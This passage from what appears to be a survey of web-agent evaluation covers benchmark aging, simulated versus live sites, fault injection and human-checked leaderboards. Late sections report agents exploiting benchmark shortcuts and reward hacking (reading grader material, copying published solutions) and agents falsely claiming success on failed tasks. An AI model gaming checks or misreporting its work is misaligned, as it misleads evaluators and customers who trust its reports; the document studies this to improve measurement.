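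The three months of upkeep give another estimate. Losing 7 of 542 tasks per quarter is about 5% a year, or about 13% if changed paths are also counted. These tasks had just passed a review, and Pan and colleagues identified milestones by page address where they could, because addresses are less likely than buttons to change when a site gets a new layout. A range of 5% to 12% a year therefore seems reasonable for tasks without dates on popular sites.

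The figure of 55 WebVoyager tasks should be treated with more caution. The developers of the open-source web agent Browser Use had earlier removed 55 tasks as "impossible", but Akkil and colleagues judged that many of those were merely difficult. Liu and colleagues describe their remaining 588 tasks as a set based on Browser Use, so they may well have dropped the same 55. Other teams removed 3 or 8 tasks from the same benchmark. Excluding tasks can raise an agent's score. Liu and colleagues' smaller agent scored 86.4% on 588 tasks, but would have scored 79.0% on all 643 if it had failed every excluded task.

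Answer keys also go out of date, even when the task remains possible. *WebFovea* (2026) examined 100 public tasks on live sites and found 13 whose reference answer no longer matched the site, either because the data had changed or because the key defined the requested quantity differently. An agent that reported the current figure would be marked wrong. The paper suggests storing a dated screenshot with each reference answer so that later testers can tell whether a key is outdated or was always wrong.

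Expired tasks count as failures unless someone removes them. If the true success rate is p and a share e of the tasks has expired, the measured rate is p × (1 − e). An agent that completes 60% of valid tasks would score 52.8% if 12% of the test's tasks had expired, and its developer might look for a fault that doesn't exist.

### What a new date does to a task

More than 75 of WebVoyager's tasks contain fixed dates, most of them now in the past. Testers usually replace these with future dates, but they don't all use the same rule. According to Akkil and colleagues, Agent-E's developers added eight months to each date, while many other teams gave no details.

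The size of the shift changes how hard the task is. Many calendars show one month at a time, so a hotel stay that begins in 20 days takes at most one click on the "next month" arrow, and a stay eight months away takes about eight. If each click had a 98% chance of working, all eight would work only 85% of the time. Availability also varies with the date, since near dates may sell out and an airline may not have published its flights for very distant ones.

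Akkil and colleagues replace the fixed dates with templates such as "from 20 days after the test to 24 days after it", which a script fills in on the day. This keeps the number of calendar clicks roughly constant from one test to the next. It doesn't keep everything constant, since a search for a hotel in Bali will return different prices and vacancies in January and in August. It can also turn a weekend trip into a midweek one unless the script checks the day of the week. (The original authors had trouble with this as well: one task asks for "the weekend of March 3-5, 2024", which ran from Sunday to Tuesday.)

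For a deployment estimate, a realistic date offset matters more than a constant one. If customers typically book flights six weeks ahead, the test tasks should use dates six weeks ahead, though a spread of offsets taken from real bookings would be better than any single offset.

### Keeping a live test valid

The easiest way to maintain a benchmark is to replay its recorded clicks on the live site and see whether they still work. Pan and colleagues did this on a schedule, followed by a human check, which took about half as much human effort per task as the original annotation. *PersonaTrail* (2026), a benchmark for personalized agents, adds a second stage. A task stays in if at least three replays reach the recorded final page. Otherwise, a capable language model tries the task with all ambiguity removed and the target named. If the model also fails, the maintainers try to repair the task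 and drop it if repair isn't feasible.

This procedure saves compute because its replays don't use a language model, but it may gradually make the test easier. When a site changes, the tasks most likely to fail the second stage are those that are still possible but too hard for the checking model. If the maintainers mistakenly drop some of these, agents with the same strengths as the checking model will have an advantage on the remaining tasks. A person should therefore try each task before deleting it.

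Editing a task can also change its difficulty. The makers of the Skyvern agent changed a request for a five-star cookie recipe to one with at least 4.5 stars. Akkil and colleagues point out that such a recipe is much easier to find. They recommend formally removing a task once it can no longer be completed and recalculating every earlier agent's score without it. This keeps the ranking fair but shrinks the test each year.

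The maintainers of several benchmarks instead promise to replace tasks. Xue and colleagues say they will substitute tasks of similar difficulty, measured by the number of steps a person needs. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) makes a similar promise for its research tasks. Step counts are only a rough guide to difficulty, because a task with few steps may still require using an awkward menu. A maintainer can check the replacements by running an unchanged older agent on both the retained tasks and the new ones. If the agent does much better on the new ones, a higher score on the revised benchmark may only mean that the tasks are easier.

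Designers can also slow a benchmark's aging by choosing tasks that time affects less. *Mind2Web 2* doesn't tie tasks to particular websites, and its judge can handle answers that vary over time. In *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) aim for tasks whose information appears on several sites and doesn't depend on the date of access, such as a school presentation on the history of video games. They still adopted a policy for finding and fixing outdated tasks, because they could not guarantee that their evaluation scripts would keep working. Choosing such tasks makes a benchmark last longer but leaves out fares, stock levels and appointments, which are much of what people would ask a booking agent to handle.

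Even a benchmark that runs in controlled containers needs maintenance. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes a review of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, that combined community reports, agents reading old runs and decisions by human maintainers. The review found issues in about a third of the benchmark. They came from changes in outside packages and websites, faulty environments, and mismatches between instructions and checkers. Because the figure includes defects of every age, it doesn't measure how quickly tasks go out of date.

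### Rerunning an agent and rejudging an old run

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that show how differently time can affect a score. The benchmark has 77 everyday requests, such as comparing products or planning a trip. A language model grades each result, partly by opening the web pages the agent cited and checking whether they support its claims.

In one experiment, researchers reran three agents built on Codex, OpenAI's command-line agent, after 30 days and graded each run promptly. Scores did not systematically decline, and the agents' ranking by average score did not change. On individual tasks, 299 of 342 pairwise orderings of the agents (87.4%) stayed the same.

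In the other experiment, they graded one set of finished runs, then graded the same runs again after 20 and 30 days. The mean score fell from 69.0% to 63.0% and then to 61.4%. Judge noise can't explain a fall of 7.6 points, since five repeated gradings of another fixed set of runs had differed by less than 1 point.

The agent did no new work in this second experiment, so nothing about it changed. Suppose it had found a flight for $180 and cited the airline's page. If the fare is $210 when the judge opens the page a month later, the page no longer supports the claim, although the claim was correct when the agent made it. Delayed grading measures how long answers stay true. This matters to a customer who reads a price comparison three weeks after asking for it, but hardly matters to one who books the same afternoon. To estimate an agent's success on the day of the request, a tester should grade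 its runs that day or save the pages it saw.

The stable scores on the rerun are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that agents can handle changes such as redesigned date pickers. On 25 of the tasks, Huang and colleagues found that an agent that could operate a browser averaged 78.4%, while one that could only search averaged 77.4%. Because operating pages adds so little on this benchmark, scores would not fall much if a new layout made pages harder to operate. The rerun also covered only a month, and all three of its agents used the same software.

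### Tasks written after the training cutoff

When a model scores lower on tasks from after its training cutoff, testers often treat this as evidence of contamination, meaning that the model learned the older tasks or their answers in training. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) examined that inference using language models that answered questions without web access.

In one study, a model wrote 1,643 difficult questions from the results in mathematics and physics papers spanning 26 months. Eight models with different training cutoffs answered them. If the models had memorized the older papers, they should have done worse on questions from papers published after their cutoffs. Instead, they did 2.19 points better on average (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 3.78).

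The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions by hiding terms in the papers' abstracts. On 400 papers from the same collection, the three models they tested scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower after the cutoff. On papers from an earlier study, three other models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower. Rewording had a similar effect on LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming problems. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown a clear drop on the original problems, but it disappeared once a model rephrased them without changing their solutions. On questions about dated news events, rewording only reduced GPT-4o-mini's drop, from 7.6 points to 5.0.

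So the form of the question can create or remove a drop even when the models' exposure to the source is the same. A drop may still come from memorized wording, which is a plausible reading of the fill-in-the-blank results, but it could also come from harder questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their unexpected rise in scores might reflect easier results in recent papers. Later questions could likewise be harder, which would lower scores without any leak. For a web agent, a later task may also involve a redesigned page.

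The absence of a drop in scores doesn't prove that a test is clean, either. Zhang and colleagues took 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo2-7B, an open model, and used a method that estimates which training documents most influenced an answer. The source paper ranked first in 77.5% of cases for fill-in-the-blank questions, but in only 17.5% for the model-written questions, so rewriting had mostly hidden the connection. The sample is small, but the result supports their warning that a test can be contaminated even when scores don't drop. If a team reworded old WebVoyager tasks and found no drop, it could not conclude that its agent had never been trained on the originals.

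Comparing two models gives better evidence. Suppose model A's training data end in January and model B's end in July, and a tester runs both in August on tasks written before January and tasks written between March and May. If A's success rate falls from 60% on the older tasks to 50% on the newer ones, while B's falls only from 65% to 64%, harder tasks probably don't explain A's larger drop, because both models faced the same tasks. B probably benefited from data that A lacked. Those data could be the tasks themselves, which would inflate B's score, or ordinary information about the sites' new pages, which would also help B's users.

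### How long a test result lasts

A temporal split best predicts performance over a gap similar to the one between its training and test data. Training an agent on pages from January and testing it on pages from April gives an estimate of its success rate about three months after training. Extrapolating that estimate to a year assumes that a site changes at a steady pace, but redesigns tend to happen all at once.

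A redesign lowers an agent's overall success rate more when the redesigned sites receive a larger share of its requests. In *TimeWarp*, the version 1 agent's success rate fell by 58%, in relative terms, between the oldest and the current design. If an agent with a 60% success rate had the same relative drop on redesigned sites, and those sites received 10% of its requests, its overall rate would fall to about 56.5%. If it worked on only one site and that site was redesigned, its rate would fall to about 25%. Both figures are pessimistic because few redesigns make decades' worth of changes at once.

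Agents' rankings can stay the same while their absolute scores change, but only if the agents are similar. The three Codex agents kept their order over a month. In *TimeWarp*, the agent trained on version 1 led the untrained model by 1 point on version 1 and trailed it by 9 on version 5. A buyer choosing between an agent tuned to particular pages and a general one should therefore compare them on a recent version of the site. The buyer should also test both in the same period, because absolute scores drift as sites change. Liu and colleagues ran all their models within one time window for this reason.

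Checking the tasks every three months is a sensible default. If 12% of tasks expire each year, about 3% would have expired by then, which would lower the measured success rate of an agent whose true rate is 60% by just under 2 points. Running the whole test much more often, such as weekly, would mostly measure noise. If an agent repeats the same 300 tasks and a fifth of the outcomes change, the 95% margin on the difference in success rate is about ±5 points.

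A new model justifies an immediate test, and so does a change to the software around it. One of Huang and colleagues' agents moved from version 2.1.305 to 2.1.311 during their evaluation. To detect changes to the sites, a company can replay a few recorded paths every day on the sites its customers use most. The replays cost little, and when one stops working, the company can rerun the agent on that site without waiting for the next quarterly test.

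## Tuning on simulated websites and working on live ones

A live test of a booking agent usually has to stop before payment. On a simulated site, the agent can complete the purchase, because the tester can reset the site afterwards. Many developers therefore tune and test their agents on simulated sites. How useful the scores are for forecasting depends on what the simulation leaves out and whether the agent was tuned on it.

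### What a simulated site provides and what it omits

In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built six simulated services, including email, a calendar and a marketplace, to train a family of web agents at Microsoft. Because they control each site's database, they can check exactly what an agent did. Their software copies the database before and after a run and lists every row that changed. A language model then decides whether the changes match the task and whether anything else changed. For a hotel booking, the list should contain one new reservation with the right dates, and it would also show any duplicate.

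In *WebForge*, Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) go further and have language models generate a small website for each of 934 tasks. In one example, the user wants to book a wedding venue for 80 guests in May. The date must be yellow or green on the venue's price calendar, the white roses must be in full bloom, and the user would prefer a Saturday. Only May 16 meets all the conditions, and the correct total is $11,440. The site issues a confirmation code at the end, and the grader compares the code and the total with an answer key.

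A coded check can still be wrong. REAL is a set of 112 tasks on copies of popular sites such as Amazon, Uber and LinkedIn. When Kara and colleagues tested agents on it, they had a language model judge the results because they considered it more accurate than REAL's own check of the stored data.

The three benchmarks omit different things. Yuan and colleagues point out that WebArena's sites have no pop-ups, cookie notices or network delays. REAL's copies behave the same way on every run, which makes results repeatable but removes the irregularities of a live site. WebForge adds pop-ups, cookie notices and delays to its sites and fills them with real images and product information. But its sites have no server behind them, and they offer tens or hundreds of products where a real shop may have millions. They also can't reproduce data that change by the second or several people using a site at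 once. For example, no other customer can buy the last $180 seat on a WebForge airline site while the agent is filling in the passenger form, as could happen on a real one.

Building a simulation can also change the mix of tasks. Yuan and colleagues generated 1,260 tasks and kept those that a checking agent could complete by following the written solution. This filter kept 89% of the information-retrieval tasks but only 64% of the consumer transactions, such as purchases and bookings. Consumer transactions were also harder for the tested models, which completed 48.3% of them on average, compared with 56.9% of the information-retrieval tasks. GPT-5.2 scored 59.5% overall but 48.7% on consumer transactions. For a company with a booking agent, 48.7% is the better starting estimate, though even that may be too high if the filter removed difficult purchases along with broken ones.

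### Transfer of skill and prediction of the live rate

Suppose a developer trains an agent on a simulated airline site, and its success rate on live airline sites rises from 40% to 50%. This shows that skill transferred from the simulation to the live web, but not that a score on the simulation predicts the live success rate. The live gain could be the same whether the trained agent completes 90% of the simulated tasks or only 20%.

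The two claims need different experiments. A tester measures transfer by comparing the live success of an agent trained on the simulation with that of an otherwise identical agent without that training. A tester measures prediction by running several unchanged agents on both the simulation and live sites and comparing each agent's two scores. Most studies that train agents on simulated sites run only the transfer experiment, because their goal is to build a better agent.

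### Training on copies and testing on live sites

In one experiment, Awadallah and colleagues tested whether skill learned on a copy of a site carries over to the original. They built replicas of four of WebVoyager's 15 sites and recorded successful runs on them by an agent based on GPT-5.4. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on these runs and tested it on the live originals. The baseline was the same model trained on a small amount of data from unrelated sites, which taught it to use the test software.

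| Live site | Baseline | With training on replicas |
|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| Apple | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Hugging Face | 59.5% | 73.0% |
| GitHub | 75.6% | 85.4% |
| All four | 73.4% | 83.4% |

The gain appeared on all four sites, although the live versions had advertisements, delays and layout differences that the replicas lacked. WebVoyager has about 43 tasks per site, or about 170 across the four. With one run per task, the 95% margin on the overall gain would be about ±9 points, so some transfer is likely but its size is uncertain.

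The baseline also had less training in total, so part of the 10 points could come from extra practice in general rather than practice on copies of these particular sites. A fairer control would have received the same number of extra runs on replicas of four unrelated sites. The comparison includes only live scores, so it doesn't test whether success on the replicas predicts success on the originals.

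Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *INFINITEWEB*, compared two sources of simulated websites, using 600 training tasks from each to control for the amount of training. They generated websites automatically, with purpose and appearance modeled on pages from a large web archive, and used reinforcement learning to train UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open agent, on them. Its success rate on the live Online-Mind2Web benchmark rose from 23.0% to 28.7%, averaged over three runs. The runs differed by only about a point, so chance variation between them can't explain the gain. When the researchers instead trained the agent on websites built by Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, its success rate reached only 23.7%.

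More practice on simulated sites is therefore not enough. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the sites. Claude Code's sites averaged 4.9 pages, compared with 12.6 for theirs, and had less complete internal logic and more inconsistencies between pages. Training on a poor simulation may raise an agent's success on that simulation while hardly changing its success on live sites.

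This is also evidence that training on simulated sites transfers to live ones, but not that simulated scores predict live scores. The simulated score would have been a poor forecast, because before training the agent completed 7.4% of tasks on the generated sites but 23.0% on Online-Mind2Web. The gap reflects differences in task difficulty as well as differences between generated and real websites. A deployment forecast would face the same problem, because customers' requests also differ from simulated tasks.

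A simulated score can be too high as well as too low. On new tasks within their six simulated services, Awadallah and colleagues measured 18.8% for Fara-7B, an earlier agent trained only on the open web, and 71.8% for Fara1.5-9B, which had trained on those services. On the live benchmark Online-Mind2Web, the same agents scored 34.1% and 63.4%. The simulated score was 15 points below the live one for Fara-7B and 8 points above it for Fara1.5-9B, so no fixed correction would work for both. The improvement between the two agents was 53 points on the simulated services but 29 on the live benchmark.

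### OpAgent's three systems

*OpAgent* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on both WebArena and a set of "wild" websites, which are live sites outside the training data. These results come from three different systems, so they don't show that one agent learned on WebArena and then succeeded on the live web.

| System | Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Recorded examples, then reinforcement learning on live sites and WebArena | 87 unseen live sites | Average judge score rose from 2.01 to 3.56 out of 5 |
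| Qwen3-VL-32B | Reinforcement learning on a local copy of WebArena | The WebArena tasks it had trained on | Success in at least one of five runs rose from 27.4% to 38.1% |
| A four-part agent, mostly using Gemini-3-Pro | Fine-tuning of the part that locates page elements | WebArena, with written tips for each site | 71.6% success |

The 72-billion-parameter model's result on the 87 wild sites is good evidence that it learned something general. But its training included live sites, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of simulated ones. The scores are averages of grades from 1 to 5 given by a language model, not success rates. A similar judge supplied the reward during training, so the model may partly have learned to produce what this kind of judge scores highly. The averages also leave out runs that met a login wall or a network failure (12 of 87 before training and 10 afterwards).

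The 32-billion-parameter model trained on the WebArena test tasks, although without seeing their answers. Its score therefore measures how well it learned those tasks and gives little information about new ones, even on the same five sites. The improvement was also uneven, with success rising from 8.2% to 42.3% on the map site but only from 34.1% to 37.6% on the store-administration site. The 38.1% figure counts a task as a success if any of five runs succeeds, whereas a customer who asks once gets only one run. For a single run, the gain over the untrained model was about 8 points.

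The four-part agent led the WebArena leaderboard in January 2026. People had written it guidelines for each WebArena site, but it would have none for a customer's request on an unfamiliar site.

None of the three systems was trained only on WebArena and then tested on the wild sites. Guo and colleagues could run that experiment by testing the 32-billion-parameter model on the 87 sites before and after its WebArena training. Until someone does, their 71.6% and their wild-site scores should not be cited together as evidence that success on WebArena carries over to live sites.

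### Whether simulated rankings carry over

A simulation that gets the success rate wrong could still rank agents correctly. Yuan and colleagues suggest that their simulated benchmark, WebForge, ranks them correctly. On WebForge, Gemini-3-Pro came ahead of Claude-4.5-Sonnet, followed by Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2. They compare this with the Browser Use Benchmark, a set of 100 difficult tasks drawn from four other benchmarks, on which Gemini-3-Pro came ahead of Claude-4.5-Sonnet and GPT-5. They say they did not carry out a formal correlation study.

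The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 are different models, so the two orderings share only two models, and two random orderings would agree on a single pair half the time. Even if GPT-5 can stand in for GPT-5.2, three models would be in the same order by chance one time in six. The second ranking also comes from another benchmark, not from real users' requests.

The ranking of models on WebForge also varies with the kind of task. Claude-4.5-Sonnet is second overall, with 69.9%, but on consumer transactions it scored 58.3%, behind Gemini-3-Flash at 65.2% and Kimi-K2.5 at 60.0%. There were only 115 such tasks, so these reversals could be due to chance. Even so, a company choosing a shopping agent can't assume that the overall ranking holds for shopping tasks.

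In the Fara1.5 results, Fara-7B, Fara1.5-9B and the GPT-5.4 agent also ranked in the same order on the six simulated services as on the live benchmarks. Almost any test would probably produce this order, because Fara1.5-9B learned from the GPT-5.4 agent's runs and was built to improve on Fara-7B. Comparing rankings is more informative when the agents are close in ability and come from different developers.

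A proper study would also need many agents. If ten agents took both tests and their scores had a correlation of 0.7, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.13 to 0.92, which is too wide to rule out much. With 30 agents, the interval would narrow to about 0.45 to 0.85. The agents should also include some that their developers tuned on the simulation, because the simulated score is most likely to overstate how well those agents do on live sites.

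### Adding network failures and changed pages

A tester can make a simulation more realistic by adding the faults that agents meet on live sites. Kara and colleagues built WAREX to do this. It intercepts the traffic between the agent and the website, and can replace a page with an error message, delay part of a page or insert a pop-up, all without changes to the agent or the benchmark. The table shows the success rates of three agents, one for each benchmark, all built on the older model GPT-4o. In the runs marked "with advice", the agent had instructions to refresh the page after a temporary error.

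| Test | No fault | Network error | Network error, with advice | Server error | Server error, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager | 42% | 2% | 41% | 30% | 41% |

The size of the drop depends heavily on the software around the model. WebVoyager's agent has instructions to go to Google when it meets an error, which helped when one site's server failed but not when the connection appeared to be broken. In the second case, one added instruction restored almost all of its success. The same instruction did not improve the REAL agent's success after network errors. The developer of a new agent therefore can't reuse these percentages and has to run the test again.

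The same fault can also do more harm on a simulated site than on a live one. Delaying some of a page's scripts hardly affected success on WebVoyager's live sites but reduced it more on WebArena and REAL. Kara and colleagues explain that simulated pages load fewer scripts, so each delayed script matters more. A tester who adds faults to a simulation at the rate seen on the live web could therefore underestimate how often the agent will succeed on live sites.

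The researchers used the bitcoin pop-up to test changes to a page's content. Some agents clicked it and then tried to do their task on the unrelated site it opened. One agent, which should have been shopping on the copy of Amazon, searched for a laptop on a prank website. The test counted clicks and reports that a task was impossible, but not completed tasks, so it doesn't show how the pop-up affected the success rate.

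*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 149 tasks across ten simulated websites. It runs each task under normal conditions and under six kinds of disturbance. Its main measure is the share of checkpoints passed, where a checkpoint is a milestone such as reaching the right page or filling in a form correctly. An agent can pass several checkpoints and still fail the task, so this share is not the task success rate.

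| Condition | What changes | Average checkpoints passed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Nothing | 53.9% | – |
| Noisy code | The page's code contains redundant and misleading elements | 49.8% | 4 |
| Failed actions | A click or typed text may have no effect | 46.1% | 8 |
| Disordered layout | Text changes size, and elements move or rotate | 45.8% | 8 |
| Pop-ups | Windows interrupt the task | 43.0% | 11 |
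| Double-click, announced | Some buttons need two clicks, and the page says so | 31.3% | 23 |
| Double-click, unannounced | Some buttons need two clicks, and the page does not say so | 26.2% | 28 |

The graduate students used for comparison passed every checkpoint in every condition, so the disturbances did not make the tasks impossible. They needed 7 steps on average under normal conditions and 10.3 when actions could fail. Each action had a 35% chance of failing, so a person who repeated every failed action would need about 7 / 0.65 = 10.8 steps. The students' average was close to this, which indicates that they noticed when an action had failed and tried again.

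The agents often reported success on tasks they had failed. In the worst condition, they reported up to 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved. These false reports can matter more than the drop in checkpoints, because a customer who delegates a booking and receives a false confirmation may not find out until check-in.

To turn results like these into a forecast, a tester needs to know what share of requests will meet each condition in deployment. The overall success rate is the average of the success rates under each condition, weighted by these shares, so a large drop under a rare fault has little effect on it. For example, the success rate of WebArena's agent fell by 70% in relative terms when it met a network error. If only 5% of requests met such an error, its overall rate would fall from 12.4% to 12.0%.

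The share of requests assigned to each condition can affect the estimate more than the choice of agent. Weighting the six StressWeb disturbances equally gives an average of 40.4% of checkpoints passed. If instead 70% of requests run normally, 25% involve pop-ups and 5% involve failed actions, the average is 50.8%. Bai and colleagues chose the strength of each disturbance and describe them as controlled approximations of real variation. The largest drop in the table comes from buttons that need a double-click, which are unusual on public websites, so it probably matters least to most customers.

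Disturbances affect the ranking less than the scores. The rank correlation between the eight models' order under normal conditions and their order under a disturbance, calculated from the published results, is 0.98 for noisy code, about 0.9 for pop-ups and 0.73 for unannounced double-clicks. The leading model, o4-mini, stayed first in five of the six conditions, but GPT-5.2 fell from fourth place to seventh when buttons needed an unannounced double-click. A buyer could use the normal test alone to choose among models whose scores are clearly different, but should test models with close scores under the faults that customers are likely to meet. All these rankings come from the same ten simulated sites, so they don't show whether the order would hold on live websites.

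### Scores that come from shortcuts

Both the forecast and the ranking assume that a successful run shows the skill the test is meant to measure. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines this assumption in 2,385 recorded runs from 15 agent benchmarks, covering tasks such as code editing, command-line use and web research.

They call a score misleading only if their audit finds evidence that the test made a shortcut available, the agent used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. An agent that opens a file it was not meant to see but does not use it has not inflated its score. The shortcuts involve finding a published solution, reading material meant for the grader, or exploiting a predictable pattern in the tasks or a weakness in the scoring. Some break no explicit rule. For example, an agent asked to design an efficient sorting procedure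 reproduced a design already known to be the best and received full marks, with no sign in the record that it had searched for a solution itself.

A language model proposes each finding and must cite the part of the record that supports it. The researchers then check the citations against the agent's actions, the submitted work and the grader's output. Where they have a comparison score for the same task without the shortcut, they calculate the inflation:

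G = S(exploit) − S(intended)

If an agent scores 1.0 with the shortcut and 0.3 without it, G is 0.7.

The audit found shortcuts and reward hacking in 67.0% of the runs on FrontierScience, a benchmark of science problems, and in 66.7% of the tasks on AutoLab, which includes the sorting task. In the paired comparisons, which cover cases where an agent used a shortcut, inflation ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. The average score on the 15 benchmarks may be inflated by less than 0.45.

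The figures for FrontierScience and AutoLab also shouldn't be applied to the web-research benchmarks in the audit, and still less to tests in which an agent operates a shop or books a flight. Finding a published answer may be enough to solve a science problem but not to place an order. Simulated sites have their own risks because the agent can reach the site's data, its code and sometimes its checker. Yuan and colleagues encrypt the stored data on their sites for this reason. Zhang and colleagues give full credit only if the record shows that the agent took the required actions and reached the right final state.

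The effect of shortcuts on a forecast depends on how often an agent uses them and how much they raise its chance of success. If an agent used a shortcut in 10% of its runs, and this raised its chance of success in those runs by 60 percentage points on average, the measured success rate would be 6 points too high. A company can estimate both numbers for its own agent by reading a random sample of the runs that passed and repeating the suspicious ones with the shortcut removed.

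## Live tasks checked by people

A tester can't open an airline's database to see whether a booking exists, so someone has to judge from the record of the run whether the agent succeeded. Developers increasingly use language models for this, but they still check the models' verdicts against human ones. The best-known live test with human judges is Online-Mind2Web, which Xue and colleagues built in early 2025 because they doubted the success rates of nearly 90% that developers were reporting on WebVoyager.

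### How Online-Mind2Web works

The benchmark has 300 tasks on 136 sites. The researchers took 167 tasks unchanged from Mind2Web, choosing ones as distinct from one another as possible, and rewrote 24 others from the same set. They took 34 more from Mind2Web-Live and wrote 75 new ones for sites with heavy traffic. They graded each task by the number of steps a person needed, which made 83 easy (up to 5 steps), 143 medium (6 to 10) and 74 hard (11 or more).

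Each run begins on a page the benchmark specifies, and the agent is told not to use Google Search. Both rules are meant to make the agent operate the site instead of finding the answer elsewhere. At least two annotators then read the task, the list of actions and the screenshots, and mark the run as a success or failure. If they disagree, a third annotator decides.

Xue and colleagues tested six agents this way. The table combines their results with the breakdown by difficulty from *Online-Mind2Web*, the software vendor Steel.dev's tracker of published scores.

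| Agent, early 2025 | All 300 tasks | Easy (83) | Medium and hard (217) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% | 83.1% | 53.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 90.4% | 43.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 60.2% | 19.4% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 55.4% | 20.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 56.6% | 18.4% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 49.4% | 19.8% |

These agents are now well out of date, but their results still show how a live test behaves. The bottom four differ by only 8 tasks out of 300, so their order means little. Three of them (SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E) all used GPT-4o with a 25-step limit.

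Operator's lead over Claude 3.7 depends on the length of the tasks. Claude completed more of the easy tasks than Operator (75 to 69) but fewer of the longer ones (94 to 115). If these rates held in deployment, Claude would succeed more often wherever more than about 57% of requests were easy, compared with 28% in the benchmark. A difference of 6 easy tasks could be chance, but the overall ranking may not hold for a buyer whose customers mostly make short requests.

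The test conditions may also have favored Operator on long tasks. Xue and colleagues limited Claude 3.7 to 50 steps and turned off its extended reasoning to save money. Operator ran in OpenAI's own web interface, where its successful runs took 2.6 times as many steps as a person needed. At that rate, a task that takes a person 20 steps would take Operator 52, which is over Claude's limit.

Most of Operator's failures (57.7%) involved filters and sorting, such as setting the wrong price range or overlooking a filter. On a travel site, such an error produces a list of real flights that don't meet the customer's conditions. A judge can easily miss the error without checking each condition.

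### The leaderboard in late 2026

The OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State University researchers who maintain the benchmark, now outsource the human checking to a company called Careerflow. Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* gives these human-checked results:

| Agent | All tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hark Handoff | 97.7% | 100% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Yutori Navigator n1.5 | 97.3% | 100% | 96.5% | 96.1% |
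| Yutori Navigator n1 | 78.7% | 90.1% | 76.2% | 71.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 77.1% | 71.3% | 55.4% |
| Enhans ACT-2 | 57.3% | 81.9% | 54.5% | 35.1% |

The last row is probably a mistake. Its four figures are identical to those Steel.dev lists for ACT-1, an Enhans agent from August 2025. Careerflow also describes a perfect score for Blink, an agent that is not in its table.

The top two agents are one task apart, so the benchmark can no longer separate the best agents. People also disagree by more than one task. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator n1.5* (2026) reports that the company's own evaluation gave the agent 94.5% and that the outside reviewers raised this to 97.3%, a difference of 2.8 points, or about 8 tasks.

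A developer pays Careerflow $3,500 to check all 300 runs, and part of the fee goes to the OSU NLP Group. The fee gives the reviewers a reason to keep developers happy, though there is no evidence that it has affected any verdict. For human evaluations, the group publishes the verdict on each task so that outsiders can check it.

A larger problem for forecasting is that the 300 tasks have been public since 2025. The OSU NLP Group asks developers not to train on them, but a developer can still tune an agent to them by fixing its failures one by one. Yutori reports that its agent Navigator n1.5 scores 88.0% on Navi-Bench v2, 9 points below the agent's Online-Mind2Web score. Yutori ran this test itself, on a benchmark that it and two partners built from everyday consumer tasks such as searching for flights and restaurant tables.

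### Tasks that a search engine can solve

Xue and colleagues built a deliberately simple agent to see why WebVoyager scores were so high. It searches Google, opens one of the results and looks for the answer there, without otherwise interacting with the website. It succeeded on 51% of 100 WebVoyager tasks spread across the 15 sites.

On 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, the same agent succeeded 22% of the time. Its success rate was nearly 50% on easy tasks, 18% on medium ones and 3% on hard ones. Unlike the full benchmark, the sample had equal numbers of each. Reweighting to the benchmark's mix only raises the overall rate to about 23%.

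Shortcuts alone can't explain why Operator scored 87% on WebVoyager and 61.3% on Online-Mind2Web. Suppose Operator solved every WebVoyager task that a search can solve, or 51% of the total. Its other successes, 36% of the total, would then have come from the remaining 49%, a success rate of 73% on those tasks. Removing the searchable tasks would therefore lower its score by at most 14 points, or about 20 if the sample of 100 understated how many tasks are searchable. The gap is 26 points, so longer tasks or stricter judging must account for some of it.

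Two other agents lost even more. The WebVoyager scores below are the developers' own, as compiled by Akkil and colleagues.

| Agent | WebVoyager | Who judged the WebVoyager runs | Online-Mind2Web, human-checked | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 89% | A program, with people rechecking its failures | 30.0% | 59 |
| Operator | 87% | Not disclosed | 61.3% | 26 |
| Agent-E | 73.2% | People | 28.0% | 45 |

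Agent-E is the most informative case because people judged it both times, so its 45-point drop can't come from replacing a lenient program with human judges, although the people may have applied different standards. The tasks and the 25-step limit probably explain most of the drop. Browser Use's developers had people review only the runs that the program had failed or could not decide. This review can correct wrongly failed runs but not wrongly passed ones, so it can only raise the score.

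The ranking changed too. Browser Use was 2 points ahead of Operator on WebVoyager but 31 points behind on Online-Mind2Web. A company that chose between them on the WebVoyager figures could have bought the agent that succeeded half as often on the harder tasks.

Whether it is a flaw for a test to include tasks that can be solved by searching depends on what customers want. Someone who asks for a museum's opening hours doesn't care whether the agent found them through the museum's menu or a search result, so the search agent's 51% score reflects real success on such requests. That score is misleading for a company whose customers want the agent to change a reservation.

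### Emergence WebVoyager and the 87% figure

Akkil and colleagues repaired WebVoyager instead of replacing it. Two annotators independently examined all 643 tasks, and the team identified 11 weaknesses in how the tasks were written and how different developers ran them.

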